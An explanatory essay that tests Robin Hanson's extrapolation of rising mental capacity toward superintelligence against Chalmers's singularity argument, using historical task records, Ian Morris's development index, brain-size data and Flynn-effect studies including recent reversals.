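# Do historical trends in mental capacity point to a vastly more capable civilisation?

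## The claim and the exchange it comes from

The economist Robin Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, wrote that “we should expect our civilization to, within centuries, have vastly increased mental capacities”. Mental capacity means the ability to carry out mental tasks such as calculating, inferring, predicting, composing and deciding. Hanson wrote mainly about humanity as a whole, including its institutions and machines, and based his prediction on history. He argued that people have collectively become far better at almost any task, and that if this improvement simply continues, the world will contain superintelligence within a few centuries.

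Hanson's paper is a seven-page commentary on a much longer article, *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published two special issues of responses to the article from philosophers, AI researchers, economists, physicists and writers. By Chalmers's count, about twelve of the 26 responses dealt mainly with whether an intelligence explosion, or human-level AI itself, would happen at all. Hanson accepted Chalmers's conclusion but disputed how much argument it needs.

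### Chalmers's three premises

The article's idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and later writers often call it the singularity. Chalmers recast the idea as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

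The argument uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises then run:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

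Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", a condition explained below. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so superintelligence should arrive within centuries. Chalmers meant these time scales to be cautious. Good had expected his machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it already does, and they call the evidence clear.

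Two arguments support the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to emulate a machine. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the second premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls extendible methods, which their users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is usually extendible because its makers can improve it. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses.

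The third premise expresses Good's idea and depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines can build a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capacity grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his conclusion, although he found the proportionality thesis plausible.

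A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People may lose interest in building such machines or forbid the research, and the machines may decline to build successors. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely. The definition is deliberately narrower than "whatever would prevent superintelligence", because that broader definition would have made the conclusion nearly empty.

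The argument relies little on historical trends. Chalmers mentions, in support of the second premise, that computing products soon become obsolete. But he thought software was the main bottleneck to AI, so he considered extrapolating hardware trends a poor way to predict when AI would arrive.

### Hanson's shorter route

In *Introduction*, the guest editor's preface to the first of the two issues, Awret (2012) reports that Hanson agrees with all three premises but denies that they are needed. Hanson thinks Chalmers describes superintelligence so loosely that ordinary growth would fit the description if it continued for long enough.

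Hanson's argument begins by calling anything "intelligent" if it performs relatively well across a wide range of mental tasks, whether it is a person, an animal, a machine, a team, a city or a nation. In that sense, civilisation has already become far more intelligent. He wrote that, for many mental tasks, people are already as far beyond their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago as those ancestors were beyond a mouse. Humanity has therefore already crossed a gap of the size Chalmers describes once, without any machine redesigning itself.

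An obvious objection is that Chalmers was talking about single minds without outside help. Hanson replied that the consequences Chalmers described, such as cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty, depend on what civilisation can do in total. He added that isolated individuals have been improving too. Average IQ scores in rich countries have risen by about three points a decade for roughly a century (the Flynn effect). If growth rates speed up again, centuries of similar gains might meet even the mouse standard. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers objected that the trend is too slow for that. Hanson continued the exchange in a blog post, *When Is “Soon”?*, where he described a future in which civilisation changes as much in the next 300 years as it did in the last 100,000.

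Chalmers and Hanson predict similar things from different mechanisms. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had debated Hanson on the subject, warns in his study of Good's idea, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), that an intelligence explosion is not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speed-up. In an intelligence explosion, research improves the minds that do it, and each improvement helps produce the next. Hanson's growth comes from a whole species accumulating innovations, at first in its genes and later in its culture and its physical and social surroundings. If every government banned AI research tomorrow and enforced the ban, a motivational defeater would block Chalmers's argument, while Hanson's would lose one source of growth, though a fast-moving one.

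Hanson hedged the prediction. He wrote that historical trends need not continue, that some capacities may have fundamental limits, and that gains in some capacities may require losses in others. He was sure of the increase for civilisation as a whole but called it only probable for individual creatures and devices. He also expected, “perhaps more weakly”, that machines will improve faster than biology and that improvement will speed up. He has since become more doubtful that growth will continue without a long interruption, because he expects populations to shrink.

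The other half of Hanson's commentary, which gives it its title, is about conflict. Chalmers feared that superintelligent successors might treat humans badly or hold alien values, and Hanson saw this as the ordinary conflict between older and younger generations. The forecast does not depend on which of them is right.

### The steps of the inference

Hanson's extrapolation contains four separate claims, although he presents it as simple and in a sense it is. A reader could accept some of the claims and reject others.

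1. *Capacity has grown across most mental tasks.* This is a claim about the past. One can check it task by task, and the check should include tasks at which people may have become worse.
2. *The causes of the growth will persist.* A trend is evidence about the future only so far as whatever produced it goes on operating. The candidates include larger populations, the accumulation of shared knowledge, better schooling and nutrition, and better machines, and they need not all last equally long.
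3. *The growth will be large within centuries.* This requires a rate as well as a direction. A quantity can rise for ever and still be only modestly higher in the year 2300.
4. *Nothing will stop it first.* Chalmers wrote this condition into each of his premises as “absent defeaters”. In Hanson's version it sits inside the words “if historical trends continue”.

Stronger conclusions require more of this. The mildest conclusion, that civilisation will be more capable than it is now, requires only that growth continue at almost any positive rate.

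Hanson's main claim is stronger because it requires a *vastly* more capable civilisation within centuries. Neither he nor Chalmers gives a number for "vastly". The closest they come to a threshold is the comparison with the mouse, though Chalmers at one point uses a hundredfold increase as a stand-in for superintelligence.

The most ambitious version of the claim adds that individual people and devices will also become vastly more capable. This addition needs its own evidence, because civilisation-level capacity and individual capacity can change independently. Civilisation-level capacity is what humanity can accomplish with all its people, institutions, records and machines together. Individual capacity is what one unaided person, or one device, can do. If the number of scientists doubled over a century and all of them gained access to a good library, civilisation-level capacity would rise,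 but each scientist working alone without books or a computer might reason no better than before.

### Three readings of a steady trend

The phrase “continue steadily” is ambiguous about what stays the same. It could mean *constant gains*, where the quantity grows by the same amount in each period, as when test scores rise by three points every decade. It could also mean a *constant growth rate*, or exponential growth, where it grows by the same factor in each period. Under a *rising growth rate*, each doubling tends to take less time than the one before.

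Doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double, helps tell patterns of growth apart. It stays fixed when the growth rate is constant and shortens when the growth rate rises. It lengthens when the quantity grows by a constant amount, because each addition is a smaller share of the total.

An invented example shows how much the readings differ. A measure of capacity starts at 1 and doubles in the first 50 years. On the rising-rate reading, each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

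| Years from the start | Constant gains | Constant growth rate | Rising growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | about 4.4 |
| 200 | 5 | 16 | about 29 |
| 300 | 7 | 64 | about 420 |

The three series are identical after half a century, and even after a full century noisy measurements might make it hard to tell the constant rate from the rising rate. After three centuries the highest series is about sixty times the lowest. A hundredfold increase takes about 250 years at the rising rate, about 330 at the constant rate and 4,950 with constant gains. “Within centuries” is a reasonable description of only the first two figures.

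The doublings in the rising series get closer together so quickly that any number of them takes less than 500 years in total, and at 500 years the formula gives no finite value. Chalmers discusses a faster case, in which machines that design their own processors double their speed after two years, again after one year, then after six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed within four years. He points out that the laws of physics would not allow this. No real quantity can follow such a curve to its end, so a rising growth rate can describe a period of history but must eventually give way to something slower.

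Hanson's commentary draws on all three readings. The IQ scores he cites show constant gains. He says that world product, the total output of the world economy and a common stand-in for humanity's overall capacity, has doubled about every fifteen years over the last century, which is a constant growth rate. Yudkowsky likewise describes world economic growth over recent decades as roughly exponential. The rising rate appears only over a much longer span. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a survey of the same debate by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, Hanson wrote that the growth rate of human capacity has increased, and that the increase has been “lumpy”, coming in a few great transitions from primates to humans, then to farmers, then to industry.

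## What humanity can do now, task by task

Hanson gave no task-by-task figures for his premise that humanity has become far better at "almost any task one can imagine". Checking it requires tasks that have a right answer and records going back decades or centuries. That excludes much of mental life, since nobody measured how wisely medieval councils decided or how well Roman letter-writers consoled the bereaved. The records also reflect what whole civilisations can do, so tests of unaided individuals are separate evidence.

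### Copying, searching, locating and calculating

Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) puts a medieval copyist's output at about 3,000 words of plain text a day. At that pace, copying a Latin Bible of roughly 600,000 words takes 200 working days. A laptop copies a file of that length in under a second, normally without error, so the time has fallen by a factor of more than five million. Searching has improved similarly. In the thirteenth century, Hugh of Saint-Cher and a large team of Dominican friars compiled a concordance to the Latin Bible, an index showing where each important word occurs. A phone can now find every occurrence of a word in the same text almost at once.

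Navigation has also become far more precise. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude to within half a degree, which is about 30 nautical miles at the equator. A phone with satellite positioning is now usually accurate to about five metres under an open sky, which is roughly ten thousand times more precise than Parliament's target.

The largest ratio comes from calculating pi, which also shows that a huge gain in performance can add very little to what people can accomplish. Ludolph van Ceulen, who died in 1610, spent years working out 35 decimal places. William Shanks published 707 in 1873 but went wrong at the 528th. As computation became cheaper, the record passed 300 trillion digits. The extra digits have almost no use, because NASA's engineers steer spacecraft between planets with 15 decimal places.

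### Weather and hurricanes

Weather forecasting is a more informative test than any of these, because it combines observation, theory and calculation, and people act on the results. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a five-day forecast was about as good as a four-day forecast ten years earlier.

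Hurricane forecasts have improved too. According to *Weather Forecasts Have Improved a Lot*, the typical error in a storm's predicted position three days ahead has fallen from more than 400 nautical miles to under 80. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, August 2026) reports a further improvement from a model that learned from decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model produces at least 50 possible futures for each storm, and forecasters can use the average track as a single prediction. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its average error five days ahead was 230 kilometres, against 370 for the leading conventional system, which was that accurate only up to about 3.75 days ahead. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), three-day forecasts are now as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that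 would previously have taken about a decade.

A few months earlier, Nath and Palmer (2026), in *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, had called for more rigorous testing before public agencies adopt such models widely. Storm strength was a particular worry, since AI weather models persistently tend to underestimate it, as Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. Alet and colleagues traced the problem to coarse training data, which blur a storm's peak winds. By adding the storm records, they beat a specialised American model on strength as well. A version of their model also ran on live storms in 2025, a harder test than replaying old ones.

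This record shows either constant gains or a constant growth rate, depending on the unit. Suppose a forecast's error grows by the same factor with each extra day ahead. Adding one day of useful range then divides the error at any fixed range by that factor. One extra day per decade is therefore both a constant gain in days and a constant percentage fall in error. Neither implies a rising growth rate, and a single jump in 2026 is not enough to establish one.

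Better forecasts, along with shelters, roads and radio, have probably saved many lives. Nath and Palmer note that four cyclones in the 1970s each killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people, whereas such storms now rarely kill more than a few dozen. Cyclone Nargis was an exception, killing more than 100,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, although Indian forecasters had warned the government about two days ahead.

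### Tasks with small gains or none

Medical diagnosis has improved much more slowly than copying or calculating. *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (Shojania, Burton and colleagues, 2003) pooled 53 sets of autopsies published between 1966 and 2002. Hospitals perform fewer autopsies than they used to and tend to choose puzzling cases. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that major errors fell by about a fifth per decade, or by half about every 32 years.

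Earthquake prediction has barely begun to work. A prediction in the strict sense gives an earthquake's place, time and size in advance, and the US Geological Survey says no scientist has ever predicted a major one. Its best-known attempt was at Parkfield, California, where moderate earthquakes had occurred about every 22 years. In 1985 the agency estimated a 95 per cent chance of another by 1993, but it came in 2004. Seismologists have become much better at related tasks. They can estimate the chance of a large earthquake in a region over several decades, and automatic systems can send a warning seconds before the shaking arrives, but a city cannot use either to decide which week to evacuate.

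Economists' record on recessions is about as poor. Prakash Loungani's *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (2001) found that the average forecast predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead. Loungani and Hites Ahir later found that, as the previous year ended, forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009. These counts may be a little unfair, since governments might prevent a recession that everyone expected, and it would then never be counted. Even so, the counts show no sign of improvement over two decades in which computers and economic data improved enormously.

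Drug research produces far fewer new drugs per dollar than it once did. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about eightyfold. The decline levelled off after about 2010. It is partly a result of earlier success, because a new drug must improve on a growing stock of good, cheap ones, and regulators now also demand stronger evidence of safety. Even so, doctors can treat far more diseases than they could in 1950, and each year's approvals add to what they can do.

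### Skills that people have handed to tools

Some abilities have declined in individuals because a tool now does the work. In 1935 the scholar Milman Parry recorded Avdo Međedović, a Montenegrin singer who could not read, performing an epic of more than 12,000 lines. Few people in literate societies can do anything similar or need to, because they can write long texts down.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory. Thirteen of the drivers were retested three years later, and those who had used GPS more since the first test showed a steeper decline. Thirteen is a very small sample, but the direction of the result is plausible.

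A more worrying possibility is that doctors who use AI become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent after. The study compared two periods, not randomly assigned groups, so other differences may explain part of the fall.

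Hanson's premise is about humanity collectively, so these losses don't undermine it as long as the tools keep working. But a civilisation can become more capable while also becoming more dependent on particular machines. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, years after dropping them, partly because an enemy could jam satellite signals. The losses are more direct evidence against the claim that individuals are improving.

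### Mental capacity has no unit

Time, cost and error rate can be compared as ratios. A task that took 200 days and now takes one is 200 times faster. "Mental capacity" has no such unit, and combining several tasks into one figure requires choosing how much each counts.

Suppose one task becomes a million times faster, another becomes twice as fast and a third doesn't change. The ordinary average of the three speed ratios is about 333,000. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios and takes the cube root, is about 126. The median is 2. All three are correct summaries, but they support very different statements about how much capacity has grown.

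Progress is also hard to compare across tasks because only some have an upper limit on performance. A perfect copy of a text cannot become more accurate. *Weather Forecasts Have Improved a Lot* gives the accuracy of the European weather centre's three-day forecasts as 97 per cent, which leaves three percentage points to gain. Going from 97 to 99 per cent looks minor, but it removes two thirds of the errors. Calculating pi has no upper limit, so an average that included it could grow for ever without anyone becoming better at anything useful.

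The comparison also depends on which tasks are listed. People who write such lists grew up in a society that values reading, calculation and the control of machines, and has improved these abilities. A forager might have listed tracking a wounded animal, remembering hundreds of plants and settling a quarrel without a court. Modern people collectively know more about plants than any forager did, but it is much less clear that they settle quarrels better. There is also no natural number of tasks. Multiplying two numbers could count as one task or a thousand, depending on how finely it is divided, so "almost any task" means a large share of an undefined total.

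### Ian Morris's index

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris made the best-known attempt to put such a long history on a single scale. His index of social development, roughly a society's ability to get things done, compares the most developed parts of East and West from the end of the last ice age to the year 2000. Currie (2014) explains in *Developing Scales of Development* that the index combines energy use per person, the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. Each of the four components can contribute up to 250 points, for a maximum of 1,000 in 2000.

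Information technology is the component closest to mental capacity. Morris estimates what share of men and women could read fully, moderately or at a basic level, and converts the shares into a literacy score of up to 100. He then multiplies that score by a figure for the speed and reach of communication, which is 0.01 for societies without electrical communication, 0.05 for the West of 1900 with its telegraphs, and 2.5 for the West of 2000. A society where every adult read fluently but nobody had a telegraph would score 1 out of 250. Athens, Song China and Enlightenment Paris all score close to zero, and nearly all the measured growth falls in the twentieth century.

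Morris chose the multipliers by judgement, and different ones would produce a different history. Bayesian Investor Blog (2015) notes that information and war-making hardly affect the index until about 1900, then rise so fast that they will soon be the only components that count. Energy dominates for most of the record, and Currie calculates that it generally supplies 75 per cent or more of the total, although Morris aimed to give the four components equal weight. An index made mostly of food and fuel is weak evidence about thinking. Erasmatazz's *Why the West Rules* (2021), a review on a personal website, also faults Morris for leaving out mathematics, science and technology.

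In a review of *The Measure of Civilization*, Morris's book about the index, Jones (2013) doubts that the underlying data are reliable enough. Errors in uncertain estimates may multiply when Morris combines them. Literacy is hard to define even now, when some countries claim that every citizen can read, and for most of history there is no relevant information. Jones admires Morris's candour but thinks the project involved a lot of "measuring anyhow".

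Currie is more favourable. Morris states his assumptions, so critics can change them and see how the results change. The broad pattern of East and West overtaking each other survives errors of 10 to 20 per cent, and it also appears in city sizes alone, which are probably the most reliable data. This supports using the index to compare the two regions, but gives much less support for using it to measure how fast capacity grew. In *Whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, an interview by Rob Wiblin, Morris describes the long record as exponential growth with large swings around it. However, the recent rise in the information scores is steep largely because of the multipliers, so it is not independent evidence of whether mental capacity has grown at a constant or a rising rate.

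### A version that could be false

"Greatly increased across a wide range of mental tasks" can be made precise without a unit of mental capacity. This requires choosing the tasks, the dates, the measure for each task and the resources allowed before looking at the results. It also requires a threshold for "greatly" and a minimum share of tasks for "a wide range". If "greatly" means a tenfold improvement in speed, accuracy, output or cost, the tasks above divide as follows.

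| Task | Comparison | Change | Tenfold gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a long text | Medieval scribe and laptop | Over 5,000,000 times faster | Yes |
| Finding a position at sea | 1714 target and satellite positioning | About 10,000 times more accurate | Yes |
| Calculating pi | 1610 and today | From 35 digits to over 300 trillion | Yes |
| Predicting a hurricane's position three days ahead | Early forecasts and recent ones | Error about five times smaller | No |
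| Diagnosing fatal illness | 1966 to 2002 | Major errors roughly halved | No |
| Predicting major earthquakes | Past century | No reliable success | No |
| Predicting recessions a year ahead | 1990s to 2009 | No measured gain | No |
| Finding new drugs per research dollar | 1950 to 2010 | About 80 times worse | No |

Three of the eight tasks pass. That share can't be generalised to all mental tasks, because the list deliberately includes failures, and the periods also differ in length. Hanson's comparison with people of a hundred thousand years ago is easier to satisfy. No forager could forecast a hurricane three days ahead, and the drug result becomes a pass if the task is curing an infection instead of finding the next medicine cheaply. Earthquake prediction fails under both comparisons.

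Past gains were therefore wide but very uneven. They were enormous where people could turn a task into storing, transmitting or calculating with symbols, slower where people had to infer the state of a storm or a patient from incomplete observations, and close to nothing for predicting earthquakes and recessions. Gains in "a wide range" of tasks over the past century are well supported, but "almost any task" is too strong. This matters for the benefits Chalmers hoped for, such as a cure for all known diseases, which depends much more on diagnosis and drug discovery than on copying text. Measurements in those two fields show slow improvement and rising costs.

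## Brain size and test scores of individuals

Hanson was less sure about individuals than about civilisation, and the skills people have handed over to tools give some reason for his caution. Evidence about unaided individuals comes mainly from fossil skulls, which show brain volume over millions of years, and from intelligence tests, which psychologists have used for a little over a century.

### Brain size

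*Australopithecus afarensis*, a human relative that lived about three million years ago, had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. The average human brain today is about 1,350 cubic centimetres, so brain volume doubled about once every 1.9 million years on average. At that rate, the next 300 years would add about 0.15 cubic centimetres.

The growth also levelled off long ago. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains of roughly modern size, and the last Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of people today.

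Anthropologists disagree about whether brains have since shrunk. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) analysed 985 skulls and concluded that brains began shrinking about 3,000 years ago. It suggested that this happened because people in complex societies could rely more on what others knew. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no decline. More than half of the skulls came from the last century or so, and few dated from the period when the shrinkage supposedly began. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that the shrinkage was real, though its date remained unsettled.

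Neither side describes a rising trend that could continue. Brain volume is also a poor guide to ability. A 2015 analysis by the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between volume and test scores among living people, so differences in volume account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

### How tests reveal a rise

An IQ score compares a person with other people. The publisher gives a new test to a representative sample of the population and sets the sample's average at 100. Fifteen points equal one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 per cent score above 130.

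Publishers repeat the process with a fresh sample every 10 to 15 years. This re-norming brings the average back to 100, so it hides any improvement between generations. Researchers can uncover the improvement in two ways, as Giangrande, Womack and colleagues explain in *To g or Not to g?* (2026). They can give the same people an old test and a new one. If the group averages 105 on the old test and 100 on the new one, the population has improved by about five points since the publisher set the old norms. Or they can give an unchanged test to successive generations, as some armies do with their conscripts.

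Old test norms can affect whether a defendant may be executed. In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. The diagnosis usually requires an IQ score of about 70 or below. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, report that professional guidelines subtract 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected a test's norms, and that courts have typically accepted the correction. In 2024, a defendant who scored 73 on an adult test from 2008 would have had a corrected score of about 68.

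### A century of gains

James Flynn found in 1984 that American IQ scores had risen by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) gives the fullest account of the worldwide rise. It combines 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013.

Scores rose fastest on fluid tests, by 0.41 points a year. These tests, such as finding the next number in a series, require reasoning but almost no prior knowledge. Scores rose by 0.30 points a year on spatial tests, in which people rotate objects in their minds, and by 0.21 on crystallised tests, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary. Full-scale scores, which average several kinds of test, rose by 0.28 points a year, or about 30 points over the whole period.

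Flynn thought the rise remarkably regular, and in Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* he describes scores moving upwards “as if guided by an invisible hand”. Pietschnig and Voracek found that the rate varied much more. Full-scale scores rose by less than one point a decade before the 1920s, then by about seven points a decade until the mid-1930s. Gains slowed to about two points a decade around the Second World War, recovered to three until 1976 and then slowed again to 2.3. Crystallised scores almost stopped rising after 1987. The familiar figure of three points a decade is therefore a long-run average, and the gains were only loosely constant.

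The likely causes of rising scores also have limits. At the start of the twentieth century, most Americans spent no more than seven years in school, whereas about half of adults now have some higher education. The economist Ole Røgeberg told Science Norway that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by between one and five points. But countries cannot keep adding years of school for three centuries. Better food and fewer childhood infections may have helped too, but further improvements add less once most children are healthy. People have also become more willing to guess on multiple-choice tests, which can raise scores only by a limited amount.

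No single cause explains all of the rise in test scores. Schooling is unlikely to account for all of the large gains in fluid reasoning, and infants' scores have risen too. Modern technology is not essential either, since children in rural Kenya gained about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998 with little access to it. Incentives may also matter. An article published by CEPR, a network of economists, links rising reasoning scores among Swedish conscripts to economic rewards. Men born in 1975 scored 4.4 percentile points higher in logical reasoning than those born in 1962. Such an effect could weaken or reverse if employers began to reward other skills.

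### Where scores have fallen, and where they still rise

Norway is the clearest case of a reversal, because nearly all young men there took an ability test for military service. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (also spelled Røgeberg) studied men born between 1962 and 1991 in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). The Week's *Why IQ levels are falling* puts the number tested at more than 730,000. Their average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.7 for those born in 1991, according to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*.

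Some researchers had blamed such declines on less intelligent parents having more children. Comparing brothers tests this idea. Younger brothers do not systematically inherit worse genes than older ones, so a decline with this cause would appear between families but not within them. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, report that scores fell by 0.33 points a year within families and 0.34 between them, or about five points over 16 years.

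That is roughly double the fall in the raw averages. One reason for the difference is that more men in the later years had no recorded score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the averages left out many men who would have lowered them. The comparison of brothers is strong evidence that a change in the men's surroundings caused the fall, but it does not show what changed.

Test scores have also fallen outside Norway. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries and an analysis that found them in 13 countries across four continents.

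The American evidence is mixed. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) analysed 394,378 adults who took a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018. Overall ability scores fell slightly, most clearly among people aged 18 to 24. Verbal reasoning scores stayed flat, while scores for mentally rotating objects rose. People chose to take the survey, so the volunteers of 2018 may have differed from those of 2006 in ways that age and education do not capture. Dworak said in *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (Northwestern University, 2023) that people might simply be getting worse at taking such tests.

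Winter and colleagues found that American scores were still rising, but slowly. They analysed trials of the WAIS-5, the 2024 edition of a widely used adult IQ test. In one trial, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both the new edition and its 2008 predecessor, in varying order and about four weeks apart on average. In another, 98 sixteen-year-olds took the new test and a children's test from 2014. Both trials implied a gain of 1.2 points a decade, less than half the usual rate. The samples were small, and the pandemic came between the old norms and the new ones.

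*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of 19,474 German fifteen-year-olds who had to work out which shapes completed a sequence. The average fell by about five points in ten years. Most of that fall, about four or five points, came between 2012 and 2018, when the test also moved from paper to computer, and only about one point came between 2018 and 2022.

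Older Europeans continued to improve. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* covers 128,610 people aged 50 and over in 22 countries. Between 2005 and 2022, successive groups got better at recalling words, naming animals quickly and doing simple arithmetic. The average participant was born in about 1941 in the first group and about 1959 in the last. Their gains may therefore come from the better schools and health care of the post-war decades, and be weak evidence about children growing up now.

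| People and test | Period | IQ points a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian men, within families | Born 1962–1975 | +2.0 |
| Norwegian men, within families | Born 1975–1991 | −3.3 |
| US online volunteers, overall score | 2006–2018 | About −2 |
| US online volunteers, mental rotation | 2011–2018 | About +4.5 |
| German fifteen-year-olds, shape sequences | 2012–2022 | −4.7 to −5.2 |
| Americans aged 16 to 90, full-scale score | 2008–2023 | +1.2 |
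| Europeans aged 50 and over, several tasks | 2005–2022 | +0.9 to +4.0 |

*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a larger analysis from the University of Vienna, suggests that these differences are at least partly real. It combines more than 3,000 score changes from 1909 to 2025, covering over two million people and more than 30 narrow abilities. Changes ranged from a loss of 1.1 points a decade to a gain of 3.0, depending on the ability. The researchers warn that tests have often not measured the same thing over time, which limits what anyone can conclude from the trends.

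Surveys of practical skills avoid some of the oddities of IQ tests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests how well adults understand texts, use numbers and solve everyday problems. It scores them on a fixed scale, so the average can rise or fall. Its latest survey, published in 2024 as *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive in a Changing World?*, covered about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Over roughly a decade, literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and stagnated or fell in every other country with comparable results. Numeracy improved in eight countries. In the United States, average literacy fell from 271 points in 2017 to 258 in 2023. Ageing populations and more people taking the test in a second language probably explain part of the decline.

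### General ability or particular skills

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this correlation with a statistical factor called *g*, or general ability. Whether the Flynn effect is a rise in *g* matters for Hanson's argument, because a general gain should carry over to tasks that nobody has tested, while a gain only in solving shape puzzles might help with little else.

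The gains do not look like a simple rise in *g*. Pietschnig and Voracek found the smallest gains on crystallised tests, which they classed as the most closely related to *g*. Giangrande and colleagues studied 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took tests at ages 7 to 15 between 1957 and 1999. Overall scores rose by about three points a decade, but on eight of the 11 subtests the gains were larger or smaller than each subtest's link with *g* would predict. Scores rose by about five points a decade on a timed symbol-matching task, with no reliable gain in vocabulary. The data end in 1999, so they cannot show whether scores have fallen since.

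Comparing generations also requires a test to measure the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. Suppose a vocabulary test includes a word that was common in 1960 but is now rare. People today will do worse on that question than people of equal verbal ability did then, so their scores will fall even though their ability hasn't. Researchers test for invariance by checking whether people with the same estimated ability find each question equally hard, whichever generation they belong to.

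This check has overturned at least one supposed decline. French adults appeared to lose 3.8 points between 1999 and 2009. But a reanalysis found that the questions had changed in difficulty and that ability had not fallen, as Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues note in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024). The German test passed the check, and Oberleiter and colleagues treat that decline as real. However, if using a computer made every question harder to a similar degree, the check could not distinguish this from a fall in ability.

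Norway is an especially good test case because its army has used the same questions since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, analysed the test's three parts separately. Scores rose until 1993 mainly because men got better at completing patterns of shapes, and later fell mainly because they did worse on word comprehension and numerical reasoning. A change in general ability explained neither trend. This doesn't weaken Bratsberg and Rogeberg's case against a genetic cause, but it makes "Norwegians are becoming less intelligent" a poor description of what they found. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions two ordinary explanations for the decline, that young men now leave calculations to digital tools and that the test's vocabulary is out of date.

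Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* that people are becoming more specialised, like a decathlete who concentrates on the javelin. The athlete's total score rises at first, but throwing well becomes a weaker guide to how well the athlete runs or jumps. If something similar has happened to mental abilities, scores on different subtests should have become less closely related.

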